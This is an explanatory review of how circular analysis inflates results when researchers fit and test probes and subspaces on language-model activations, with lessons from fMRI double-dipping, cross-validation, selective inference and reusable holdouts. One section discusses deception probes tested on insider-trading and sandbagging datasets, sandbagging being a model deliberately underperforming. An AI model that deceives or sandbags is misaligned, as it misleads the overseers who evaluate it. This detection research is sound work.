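# Guarding against circularity when testing probes and subspaces in neural networks

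## Probes, subspaces and circular measurement

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Much of this research tests whether a language model's internal numbers contain information about a concept, such as the language of a text, the mood of a review or the truth of a claim. Researchers usually do this by fitting probes or subspaces to those numbers. Fitting always returns something, whether or not the concept is there, so researchers who test carelessly can mistake a product of the fitting for a discovery. A result is circular if the method of measurement would produce it, wholly or partly, even if the claimed property were absent.

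### Activations, probes and a running example

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents the truth of a statement. She writes 200 short statements about cities, arithmetic and animals, half of them true and half false, and runs each through the model. For each statement, she records the activation at a middle layer and the last token. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one token position for one input, and a token is a word or a piece of a word. Activations in this model have 4,096 numbers, so each statement becomes a point h in a 4,096-dimensional space.

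Why look for directions in that space? Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe a widely used model in which an activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by the value of its feature on that input. If truth is one of the features, true statements should lie further along its direction than false ones. A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers fit to predict a property from activations. A linear probe computes a score

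s(h) = w · h + b

and classes the statement as true when the score is positive. Fitting the probe means choosing the direction w and the offset b. The simplest choice for w is the difference-of-means direction, w = μ(true) − μ(false), the vector from the average activation of the false statements to the average activation of the true ones.

One direction may not be enough for a concept. A subspace is the set of activation vectors that a few chosen directions span, and its rank is the number of independent directions among them. To find the part of an activation that lies inside a subspace of rank k, the researcher projects it onto k perpendicular directions of length one:

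Ph = (u₁ · h)u₁ + … + (uₖ · h)uₖ

The ratio ‖Ph‖² / ‖h‖² is the share of the activation's squared length inside the subspace. A vector pointing in a random direction has an expected share of k/4,096, where k is the subspace's rank, or about 0.07 per cent for rank three.

To decide whether her probe works, the researcher needs a test statistic, the single number, computed by a stated rule, on which the test turns. A common one is the AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores above a random false one:

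AUROC = P(s(h⁺) > s(h⁻))

A value of 0.5 indicates chance performance, and 1 indicates perfect ranking. She also needs a null distribution, which is how the statistic is distributed when the claimed property is absent but the procedure is unchanged. She can approximate it by shuffling the true and false labels and repeating the whole procedure, including the fitting, a thousand times. The p-value, p = P(T₀ ≥ T), is then the share of null results T₀ that are at least as high as the real result T. It is valid only if the shuffled runs include every step of the real run.

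### Three sources of circularity

Suppose first that the researcher scores her probe on the statements she used to build it. This is data circularity, in which the same data are used to choose or fit the probe and then to test it. It can produce a near-perfect score even when the activations contain no information about truth. Suppose each activation consists of 4,096 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The averages of the two classes still differ slightly by chance in every coordinate, and w contains all of these differences. The average scores of the two classes along w therefore differ by ‖w‖², while scores within a class have a standard deviation of about ‖w‖, so the gap is about ‖w‖ standard deviations. With n statements per class in d dimensions, ‖w‖ is about √(2d/n), which here is 9. The AUROC is about Φ(√(d/n)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Here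 that is Φ(6.4), which is indistinguishable from 1, although the same probe would score around 0.5 on 200 new statements.

Collecting more statements reduces the inflation slowly. By the same formula, 4,096 statements per class would still give 0.84 on pure noise, and 40,960 would give 0.62. The same mechanism operates in a real model, but these figures overstate the inflation there because real activations vary far more along some directions than others, which makes the effective number of dimensions smaller.

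Fresh statements remove that problem but not definitional circularity, which arises when researchers define the target or the subspace in terms of what they then report as found. Suppose the researcher computes three difference-of-means directions, one each from the city, arithmetic and animal statements, and defines the "truth subspace" as their span. If she then reports that truth on all three topics occupies only three dimensions out of 4,096, her result follows from the definition, because any three vectors span at most three dimensions. Three new directions from new statements would give the same result. To make a claim that could fail, she has to measure something that the definition leaves open. She could take a fourth topic, such as chemistry, and measure what share of its truth direction falls inside the subspace, compared with the 0.07 per cent expected for a random direction (or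 the higher baseline for real activations, which are concentrated in some directions). *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* makes a related distinction between circular analyses of noise and circular analyses of existing knowledge, and warns that the latter can be just as hard to notice.

The researcher's own decisions can also introduce circularity. She now keeps a second set of statements for testing and never fits anything to it. At layer 16 the AUROC is only 0.55. She tries some later layers, then another token position, then leaves out the arithmetic statements because the model is bad at sums, and at layer 21 she gets 0.68 with a p-value below 0.05. She had a reason for each change, but she used the test statements to choose the analysis, so they no longer provide an independent test of it. If 20 independent analyses each have a 5 per cent chance of a false positive,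 the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The chance is lower when the analyses overlap, as they do when they use the same statements, but a count of the analyses she ran omits those she would have tried if the earlier results had been different. The same problem would arise if she had kept the analysis and changed the hypothesis from "truth" to "truth about geography" after seeing the results.

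*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes an example of this circularity from neurophysiology. A manipulation leaves the average firing rate of a population of neurons unchanged. The researchers notice that some neurons' rates rose and others fell, so they split the population by baseline activity and find a significant interaction. The split creates this effect, because neurons whose measured rates happened to be low at baseline will tend to have higher ones the next time, whatever the manipulation did.

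Researchers can guard against revisions of this kind with an advance commitment, a dated record of the hypothesis, statistic, threshold and analysis rules made before the result could be known. If they file this record with an outside party that can vouch for the date, it is a preregistration. Analyses that follow an advance commitment are confirmatory, while those chosen after seeing relevant data are exploratory.

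### Confounds and unused representations

A probe can also mislead without any circularity. Suppose the researcher made her false statements by adding "not" to true ones. The false statements are then longer, so length is confounded with truth, and the probe may be separating long sentences from short ones. A held-out test does not catch this, because the information really is in the activations and the AUROC will stay high on new statements written the same way. The AUROC drops sharply once she matches the two classes for length. She misidentified the property the probe detects, but the measuring procedure did not create the signal.

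The model may also represent truth without using it. A clean AUROC on well-matched new statements is evidence only that truth is readable at this layer. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale that runs from presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation, and they place a successful probe near the lower end. A claim near the upper end requires researchers to intervene on the feature and measure the change in behaviour. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal account of such tests. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on one input while fixing some internal quantity to the value it would have had on another. Here she would run the model on a false statement, replace the component of its activation along w with the component from a true statement, and see whether the model's answer about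 the statement changes. If it doesn't, that weakens the claim that the model uses this direction to judge truth, but not the claim that truth is readable at this layer.

### The concept's origin in brain imaging

Neuroscientists met these problems earlier in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygenation in small cubes of brain called voxels. There are typically some 100,000 voxels, too many to report in depth, so researchers select which to analyse. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues called using the same data for selection and for analysing the selection "double dipping". They examined all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found that 57 (42 per cent) contained at least one analysis whose results were not independent of the selection. Another 20 gave too little detail to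 judge. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since the main claims did not always depend on the distorted analysis and the distortion could be small.

Their first demonstration is close to probing. Subjects looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Using all the scanner runs, the analysts selected every voxel in one brain region that differed between any two conditions at p < 0.001. They then trained a linear classifier on the odd runs and tested it on the even ones. It decoded both the object's category and the subject's task with over 90 per cent accuracy, where chance was 50 per cent. The same analysis of random numbers gave equivalent results. When they selected voxels without using the test runs, accuracy fell to chance for both the random numbers and the task. Accuracy for category fell to about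 75 per cent but remained significantly above chance.

One of the two findings was real but inflated, the other was spurious, and the circular analysis gave no way to tell them apart. The training and test runs were kept separate when the classifier was fitted, but the voxels had already been selected using data from both. The truth researcher would make the same mistake if she chose her layer using all 200 statements and divided them afterwards. Kriegeskorte and colleagues treat selecting and fitting as one operation, because a linear classifier gives each voxel a weight, and selection is weighting with only zeros and ones. They add that a hyperplane in 100 dimensions can always separate 100 data points perfectly, even if the points come from identical distributions. With 200 statements in 4,096 dimensions, perfect separation of the training data is likewise no evidence that the classes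 differ.

In a second demonstration, they simulated a region with a true effect, which responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They used a properly corrected search to find voxels where A exceeded D, then compared A with B in the voxels they found. Although the true difference between A and B was zero, the comparison was significant at the 5 per cent level in 20 of 100 simulations. Voxels at the edge of the region had been included partly because noise had raised their response to A. Selection that looks neutral can also bias the comparison. If researchers pick voxels by their summed response to A and B but have less data for B, the noisier B average has more influence on which voxels pass, and the later comparison is biased towards B. A probing study with many true statements and few false ones could have the same problem if it selects neurons by their overall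 activity.

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, started from numbers that looked too good. Some studies reported correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality scores. But measurement error limits what anyone can observe:

r(observed) = r(true) × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Personality scales have a reliability of about 0.8 and fMRI measures about 0.7, so even a perfect underlying relation should produce a correlation of no more than about 0.74. Vul and colleagues collected 55 articles with 274 significant correlations and asked the researchers how they had computed them. They got answers for 53 articles, and in 28 of these the researchers had correlated every voxel with the personality measure, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported the correlation in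 those same voxels. Vul and colleagues simulated this procedure on pure noise, with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels, and got very high correlations and convincing scatterplots. They also applied it to 3,315 stocks over ten trading days, keeping those that correlated with the temperature on an Alaskan island, and the average correlation for the stocks they kept was −0.87.

The paper drew several replies. In the main one, *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) argued that a whole-brain search is a valid single-step test that identifies regions with reliable correlations, and that the figures reported afterwards only describe what it found. They also argued that noise alone would rarely produce large correlations at typical sample sizes, that the 0.74 ceiling rested on inaccurate assumptions, and that the average inflation, based on Vul's own data,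 was about 0.12, which they called modest.

The first argument is sound but limited. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies”*, accepted that a properly corrected search can establish that a correlation differs from zero. Without correction, such searches find activity almost anywhere, even in a scan of a dead salmon. But they maintained that the reported correlations were inflated. Of the 78 correlations above 0.74, 66 came from circular analyses. The studies that reported 0.8 or more had 12 subjects on average, fewer than the 18 that Lieberman and colleagues had taken as typical. In the only reanalysis they knew of, a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56 under cross-validation, so the variance explained fell from roughly 66 to 31 per cent. One reanalysis cannot establish the average inflation. The estimate of 0.12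 is also weak, because it compares the circular correlations with published independent ones, most of which had also been selected for significance.

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, calculated how much reporting only significant correlations inflates them. With 20 subjects and a threshold of p < 0.005, a true correlation of 0.4 reaches significance only 13 per cent of the time, and the significant estimates average 0.69. This inflation occurs even in regions fixed beforehand, and Yarkoni blamed it more on small samples than on circular selection. Testing probes on separate data therefore does not prevent inflated results if researchers report only the significant probes.

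Five researchers with differing views of the dispute, including Vul, Kriegeskorte and Lindquist, later compared their answers in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*. They agreed that slight distortions were common and severe errors less common, that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size, and that inference from them is never acceptable. They also saw no reason to discourage exploration, but they disagreed about whether papers should report circular estimates at all, even with a warning. For the truth probe, a search over all layers with a proper correction can show that some layer carries information about truth. The AUROC at the best layer will still be too high until the researcher measures it again on other statements.

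One of the neuroscientists' objections is weaker for neural networks. Nichols, one of the five, complained that researchers cannot afford to scan a second set of subjects just to measure an effect's size, but new statements for testing a probe cost very little. Networks also lack scanner noise, and Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's internal variables with perfect precision. Chance affects a probe's score mostly through the particular statements the researcher wrote, so what counts as independent data depends on how far she wants to generalise. The five made the same distinction for brain scans, where separate runs are enough for a claim about the people scanned, but a claim about the population needs new people. Similarly, new sentences about the same cities can support a claim about those cities. A claim about truth in general needs topics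 that were not used to build the probe, and a claim about language models in general needs other models.

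## Keeping the data that test a probe apart from the data that built it

The simplest protection against data circularity is to score a probe on statements that played no part in building it. This can be hard because shared wording, preprocessing and the choice of layer can all leak information from one set of statements to the other. The damage depends on how well the probe can fit noise and how many options the researcher chose from, both of which she can calculate.

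### How well a probe fits noise

In the noise example, the class averages lay about 9 standard deviations apart along w on the statements that built the probe. This happens because the class averages differ by chance in each coordinate, with a variance of 2/n, and over d coordinates these differences add up to a squared gap of about 2d/n. Using fewer dimensions shrinks the gap but does not remove it. If the researcher first projects the activations onto ten directions chosen without the labels, the class averages still lie 0.45 standard deviations apart on the training statements, which gives an AUROC of 0.62.

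Methods that search for a separating direction, such as logistic regression, fit the training data even better. A theorem that Cover published in 1965 counts the ways of labelling m points in N dimensions that a hyperplane through the origin can separate. In the form that *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) uses, the count is

C(m, N) = 2 × [ (m−1 choose 0) + (m−1 choose 1) + … + (m−1 choose N−1) ]

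The m points must be in general position, which means that no N or fewer of them are linearly dependent. There are 2ᵐ ways to label them. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) notes that a hyperplane can separate all of these labellings when m is at most N, and exactly half when m is 2N. The truth probe's offset acts as one more dimension, so N is 4,097. The probe can therefore separate any labelling of 4,097 statements, including one decided by coin flips. The share of random labellings it can separate is still about 98 per cent at 8,000 statements, then falls to half at 8,194 and to about 1 per cent at 8,400. Perfect separation of the training statements is surprising only when there are more statements than that, and few probing datasets are so large.

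### Choosing the best of many layers

Now suppose the researcher has 400 new statements for testing, half of them true, and the activations are still noise. With n⁺ true and n⁻ false statements, the AUROC of a fixed probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

SD = √( (n⁺ + n⁻ + 1) / (12 n⁺ n⁻) )

which is 0.029 here. The median distance from 0.5 is then about 0.02. If she tries K independent layers and keeps the one furthest from 0.5, the winner lies within a distance x only if all K layers do. The median distance of the winner therefore solves (2Φ(x/SD) − 1)ᴷ = ½. For 20 layers it is about 0.06, which is enough to pass a two-sided 5 per cent test designed for a single layer.

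The same formula gives these median distances from 0.5 on pure noise:

| Independent options tried | 200 test statements per class | 20 test statements per class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 60 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 300 | 0.09 | 0.28 |

When the test set is small, a researcher could easily mistake noise for a moderately good probe. With 20 statements per class, the best of 20 noise layers typically has an AUROC of 0.70 or 0.30.

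Real layers are not independent. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar activations. A false statement that scores high by accident at layer 20 will usually score high at layer 21 too. If 20 layers vary only as much as five independent ones, the median distance falls to 0.04. The researcher does not know the effective number of independent layers beforehand, which is one reason to estimate the null distribution by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole search over layers.

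Choosing among three token positions at each of 20 layers gives 60 options, and allowing five possible ranks for the subspace raises that to 300. These options overlap as well (a rank-three subspace usually contains the rank-two one), so the table overstates their effect. The sign also matters when the method does not fix it. A principal component, one of the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, can point either way, and a researcher who orients it after seeing the test labels turns an AUROC of 0.44 into 0.56. Choosing which components to keep is riskier still, because the best single component out of 100 would typically reach 0.58 on noise, and the researcher can then combine several good ones.

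Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated that kind of combination in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. She then built a classifier by summing the 500 with the strongest training correlations, each multiplied by the sign of its correlation. The classifier was over 63 per cent accurate on both sets, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 per cent.

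The 63 per cent figure can be reconstructed from the number of noise attributes that pass the filter, which is about 5 per cent of them, or roughly 500. Each is shifted towards the right answer in the holdout set by 0.015 standard deviations, but the sum of 500 such attributes is shifted by 0.34 of its own standard deviation, and Φ(0.34) is 63 per cent. Dwork and colleagues note that neither cross-validation nor the bootstrap (resampling the data with replacement) solves the problem if the analyst uses it to check the correlations, because she would still be using the same data to screen the attributes and evaluate the final classifier. A researcher who screens neurons on her test statements and then scores the combined probe on them has the same problem.

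### From a held-out set to unseen models

A held-out test set works if the researcher divides the statements before she computes anything. She fits the direction, the offset, the principal components and any rescaling of the activations on the training part, then applies them unchanged to the test part. Preprocessing that ignores the labels usually leaks less than selection that uses them, but fitting it on the training part alone is no harder. She causes a larger leak if she changes the layer after looking at the test score.

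A random split also puts related statements in both the training and test sets. "Lyon is in France" may end up in the training set and "The city of Lyon is in France" in the test set, so a probe that has learned something about Lyon can score well without detecting truth. Grouped splits prevent this by keeping all statements with the same template, city or topic in the same set. For example, a researcher can fit the probe on cities and arithmetic and test it on animals. Grouped splits don't remove cues that all the groups share. If the researcher made the false statements in every topic by inserting "not", the probe can rely on "not" even in a topic it wasn't trained on. Grouping also reduces the effective sample size for claims about new topics, since three topics provide only three scores on an unseen topic, however many statements each contains.

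When data are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation. In the five-fold version, they divide the data into five parts, fit on four, test on the fifth and rotate. But if they repeat this with several settings and report the best score, they have used the test data to choose the setting. Nested cross-validation avoids this by adding an inner loop that chooses the setting using only the four training parts, before the fifth is used for testing.

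Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used this design where overfitting was certain. The paper tested whether activations in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, predict how it will respond to requests that conflict mildly with commonly trained values. The model asked for clarification on 42 of 100 such requests and did something else on the other 58. Each activation had 8,192 numbers, so by Cover's result a linear probe could fit any labelling of the 100 requests. Jalal-Kamali recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the response began, at every fourth layer. Jalal-Kamali measured accuracy with five outer folds and used an inner loop to choose the strength of a penalty on large weights, then shuffled the labels and reran the whole procedure 200 times for each layer.

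Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, rose from 0.63 at layer 0 to between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 onwards, peaking at 0.866. From layer 16 onwards it exceeded all 200 shuffled runs. The nested cross-validation selected the penalty but not the layer, so the peak is the best score from 20 layers and probably a little too high. This matters little, because 11 layers in a row scored within about 0.04 of one another. A more serious limitation is that the same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a much smaller Llama model that had not produced the responses. Much of what the probe detects is therefore a property of the prompts, probably their ambiguity, which cross-validation cannot remove.

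Jalal-Kamali also split the requests in half to test the difference-of-means direction by intervention. Jalal-Kamali fitted a direction on 50 requests, removed it from the activations at every layer while the model answered the other 50, and then swapped the halves. Clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 in one half and from 23 to 5 in the other, while removing a random direction left 19 and 23. The two fitted directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, whereas two independent noise directions in a space with that many dimensions would have a similarity of roughly zero.

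Ridge regularisation, an alternative fitting method, gave directions that separated the test requests about equally well (AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.91, against 0.89 and 0.96), but the directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of only 0.29. A good score on held-out data therefore does not show that a direction is stable. The split between fitting and test data was also not quite complete, because Jalal-Kamali chose layer 40 for its place on the accuracy plateau, and all 100 requests had helped to locate that plateau.

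A locked test set closes this gap. The researcher sets some statements aside at the start, makes every choice using the others, and tests the finished procedure on the locked set once. If she revises the probe after a disappointing result and tests it on the locked set again, that set becomes an ordinary held-out set. Locking the set also does not help if its statements share a flaw with the rest, such as the missing "not" in every true sentence.

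A researcher might also be tempted to add test statements until the result becomes significant. Ordinary p-values do not allow for this, because each extra look is another chance of a false positive. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) offers a method for monitoring an evaluation while it runs. It covers causal claims about a network's components or about simplified models of its computation. Each trial samples an input and an intervention and produces a score within fixed limits. The method estimates the average score with "anytime-valid" bounds, which hold whenever the researcher stops. Tests on digit classifiers and on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, confirmed some high-fidelity claims and found that some differences between methods lacked statistical support. The results also depended on how the interventions were sampled, so a researcher could still change the answer by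 changing the sampling.

A researcher can test a claim about networks in general by predicting something about models she has not examined. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. Researchers must preregister the predictive criterion before they generate the test data, then intervene on the mechanism with controls, and finally check, without retuning anything, that the claim holds under new conditions.

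Bugaud applied it to Elman networks, small recurrent networks that process a sequence one step at a time. The hypothesised mechanism involved dimensions of the network's state that do not vary with the input. Blind predictions on 300 newly trained networks had an AUROC of 0.97. At the preregistered cut-off, 97.8 per cent of the positive predictions were correct, and 92.0 per cent of the true cases were identified. Thirteen of the 15 candidate hypotheses failed their preregistered thresholds, so the procedure could reject claims. New networks trained in the same way can still share features peculiar to that training. The final stage partly addresses this by testing the claim at 12.5 times the original scale with all settings frozen, and the claim held in 160 of 160 cases. The procedure is limited mainly by the supply of models. Researchers can train hundreds of small recurrent networks, but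 for large language models they have to rely on the few that developers release, which may share much of their training data.

### A component search guided by target labels

Whether test data are independent also depends on the claim being tested. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained deception probes on one dataset of role-playing scenarios and tested them on three others, two involving insider trading and one involving sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The probes used activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They transferred unevenly, with an AUROC of 0.874 on one insider-trading dataset, 0.706 on the other and 0.606 on sandbagging.

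Yoo and Skapars then asked whether a better choice of subspace would help. They computed the first 100 principal components of the role-playing activations and selected from them greedily, starting with none and repeatedly adding the component that most improved the AUROC on the target dataset. They stopped when no addition gained more than 0.001. The probe's weights always came from the role-playing data, but they used labelled target examples to choose the components. The search kept between 8 and 15 components on average. The AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. Taking the same number of components in order of variance did much worse on both.

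The search used four fifths of the target examples, and these scores came from the held-out fifth. This supports the claim that there are a few components on which a role-playing probe works for, say, sandbagging. It does not show how well the probe would do on a kind of deception for which nobody has labels, because the search used labels for the target kind. Yoo and Skapars therefore call the result an upper bound and not an unbiased estimate of transfer. They are right about the direction of the bias, but a greedy search can miss the best subset, so the true maximum may be higher.

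Yoo and Skapars also tried a selection method that needed no target data. A language model described each component from the role-playing examples at its two extremes, then rated how well the contrast between them was likely to generalise. A probe on the 19 top-rated components reached 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset and 0.662 on sandbagging, recovering 78 per cent and 25 per cent of the gap between the original probe and the greedy search. These scores are a better guide than the greedy search's to what a researcher could achieve on an unfamiliar kind of deception. Information from the target datasets could still have leaked through the choice of layer. Yoo and Skapars took layer 15 from earlier work, which had found the highest cross-domain AUROC there. If that work used the same target datasets, their labels influenced the choice.

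### Statistical alternatives to a fresh test set

The basic remedy is sample splitting, in which the researcher uses one part of the data to choose what to test and the other part to test it. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) points out the main advantage, which is that she can choose in any way she likes, provided the choice is independent of the second part. She can plot activations, follow hunches and change her mind. But splitting leaves less data for the test, which makes the result less precise. Using half of her 400 test statements to choose a layer raises the standard deviation of the final AUROC from 0.029 to 0.041. The split is also arbitrary, and another random split might favour a different layer. The same paper proves that splitting is inadmissible for controlling the chance of any false positive, which means some other procedure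 does at least as well in every case and better in some.

Selective inference corrects for the selection instead of splitting the data. To show why a correction is needed, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulate a contest among candidates measured with normally distributed noise. An ordinary 90 per cent confidence interval for the winner contained its true value in under 1 per cent of simulations when there was no signal, in 78 per cent with a medium signal and in 89 per cent with a strong one. Selection does the most harm when the signal is weak, because with a strong signal the same candidate wins almost every time.

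The correction replaces the usual null distribution with the distribution given that this particular candidate won. Suppose that the best of several independent layers scores 2.5 standard deviations above chance and the runner-up scores 1.0. Ignoring the selection, the one-sided p-value is 0.006. But the winner had to score above 1.0 to win, so the corrected value is

p = P(Z ≥ 2.5) / P(Z ≥ 1.0) = 0.04

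If the runner-up had scored 2.3, the corrected value would be 0.58. Neighbouring layers usually have similar scores, so this method could find nothing even when truth can plainly be read from all of them. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge in their review that conditioning can remove almost all power in some cases.

They still prefer it to a Bonferroni correction, which widens every interval to allow for the number of candidates. In a simulation with one truly better candidate, Bonferroni intervals with nominal 90 per cent coverage contained the winner's true value 98 per cent of the time overall, but only 81 per cent of the time when the wrong candidate had won. The overall guarantee is enough for a researcher who only wants to know whether any layer contains information about truth. If she goes on to use the winning layer in a monitor, the conditional guarantee is more relevant, because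 she needs a reliable estimate for that layer.

Data carving is a compromise between the two approaches. The researcher selects on one part of the data, then tests on the other part plus any information in the first part that the selection didn't use. According to *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014), this can be far more powerful than plain splitting, but the test's cut-offs can be hard to compute. Both carving and full selective inference need an explicit selection rule to condition on, which she doesn't have if she settled on layer 21 after looking at some plots.

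Using separate datasets does not prevent circularity when the groups being compared come from clustering. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, found that false positives remain extremely common when researchers define groups by clustering one dataset and then test whether the group averages differ in another. This happens because they assign each new observation to a group using the same values that they then compare. For example, if a researcher uses one dataset to find the middle of a single bell curve and splits a second dataset at that point, the averages of the two halves will differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. The same problem would arise if she clustered activations, assigned new activations to the nearest cluster and reported that a probe could tell the clusters apart.

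Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, address such cases by splitting every observation instead of the set of observations. For a normal observation X with variance σ², the even version draws noise e with variance σ²/4 and forms

X₁ = X/2 + e and X₂ = X/2 − e

Both parts contain half of X, which makes them covary by σ²/4, but the noise enters them with opposite signs and cancels this covariance, so the parts are independent. A researcher can then cluster on X₁ and compare the groups on X₂. *Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (2023) shows that sample splitting and thinning are special cases of one principle. When observations are independent and identically distributed, the two methods divide the information equally. Thinning works better when a few observations carry most of the information, since a random split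 may put them all on one side.

The method works only if σ² is known. If the researcher assumes half the true variance, the two parts have a correlation of one third and the test is circular again. For activations, she would need the covariance of all 4,096 coordinates, which 200 statements are too few to determine. It is also unclear what the noise would be, because a network normally computes the same activation each time it processes the same statement. The thinning paper by Neufeld and colleagues applies the method to counts of gene activity in single cells, where a noise model is easier to justify.

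Dwork and colleagues designed their reusable holdout to let a researcher use the same holdout set repeatedly. She has full access to the training data but can query the holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. She submits a function that gives each example a score between 0 and 1, such as whether the probe classified it correctly. The algorithm compares the average scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training average. Otherwise it returns the holdout average with added noise and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it returns no more results. Because the results depend very little on any single holdout example, she cannot gradually fit her probe to the holdout set. In the noise experiment, this removed the false 63 per cent accuracy. In a second experiment, with 20 weakly informative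 attributes, the researcher could still find a good classifier.

The guarantee assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, which statements built from a few templates are not. It is also expensive. For m queries, a budget of B, a tolerance of τ and a failure probability of β, the simpler of their two bounds on the size of the holdout set works out, at ordinary settings, as

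n ≥ 1536 B ln(4m/β) / τ²

With 100 queries, a budget of 10, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula for the reusable holdout requires about 13.8 million statements. Using a fresh test set for every query would take about 41,500 statements in total under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound. The reusable holdout's requirement grows only logarithmically with the number of queries, so it eventually needs fewer statements than fresh test sets do, but at these settings only after some 30,000 queries. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiments than their proof requires, and 10,000 holdout examples were enough to prevent overfitting.

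They also prove a simpler bound that makes no assumption about the distribution of the data. A researcher who has received only k yes-or-no answers from a test set has seen one of at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers. Her next analysis is therefore at most 2ᵏ times as likely to give a false positive as it would have been on untouched data. After ten questions such as "Is the AUROC above 0.7?", a test whose false-positive rate on untouched data is 1 in 100,000 has a rate of at most about 1 per cent. If she sees the exact AUROC each time, she receives many more bits per question, and the bound soon becomes useless.

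## Targets and subspaces whose definition contains the result

Sample splitting, locked test sets and reusable holdouts protect against chance patterns in a particular set of statements, but not against definitional circularity, where the researcher builds the result into the rule that constructs her target or subspace. She applies the same rule to every new dataset, so she gets the same result each time.

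### Working out what the definition guarantees

Suppose the truth researcher computes difference-of-means directions for cities, arithmetic, animals and chemistry, scales each to length one, and finds the rank-three subspace that fits the four best. For any four such directions, this subspace contains at least 75 per cent of their squared length on average, even if they are perpendicular and have nothing in common, because it leaves out only one dimension of four. So if she reports that her subspace contains 78 per cent of their squared length, compared with 0.07 per cent of a random direction's, that is not strong evidence that the topics share a representation of truth.

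New statements would give at least 75 per cent again, and an early timestamp would not help either. She could register the prediction "more than 70 per cent" a year beforehand and it would be certain to come true. A result E changes the odds of a hypothesis H by the factor

P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

If the construction guarantees E, the denominator is 1 and the factor cannot exceed 1, whenever she made the prediction.

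To check for circularity, the researcher derives the value the test statistic would take if the model lacked the property but the construction stayed the same. Sometimes she can derive it with algebra, as here. Otherwise she can simulate it by randomizing only the link she wants to test and keeping everything else the construction uses. If the derived value equals the reported one, the construction entails the result. If it is only higher than the baseline she had assumed, her baseline was wrong, and only the excess over the derived value is evidence. Her 78 per cent should be compared with 75 per cent. The same result would be remarkable for a topic she had left out of the fit, where the baseline is far lower.

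### A target made from the model's own loss

Few published cases are as clear-cut as this. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, asked whether activations in the middle of a language model reveal errors that the model's confidence does not. The loss ℓ on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it, and the confidence c is the highest probability that the model gave to any token. Carmichael fitted a linear regression of loss on confidence and on the length of the activation, then labelled each token by whether its loss was higher than the regression predicted:

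ε = ℓ − (a₀ + a₁c + a₂‖h‖), target = 1 if ε > 0

A linear probe learned to predict this label from the activation. The test statistic was the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss, controlling for confidence and activation length. On GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, these controls reduced the correlation from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, they removed 60 per cent of the raw correlation on average. Some of that fall was inevitable, because the loss equals −ln c, where c is the model's confidence, whenever its top guess is right.

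The same two control variables define both the target and the test statistic, a circularity that Carmichael acknowledges. Subtracting a variable from two quantities does not normally make the remainders correlate. If the controls removed everything that confidence and length can explain, and the activations contained nothing else about the loss, the statistic would be about zero on new text. The shared definition therefore does not create the signal by itself, but the statistic could still reflect effects of confidence and length that the controls miss.

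Carmichael reports six tests. Fitting the regression on separate documents changed the statistic by at most 0.017 in four models. Hand-made summaries of the activation, such as its length or the share of active units, scored zero or slightly below. The learned probe scored only 0.091 on Llama 3.2 3B, and a probe trained on web text scored −0.029 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Random untrained probes scored near zero in most models, and probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.014, compared with 0.292 for the probe trained on the real labels.

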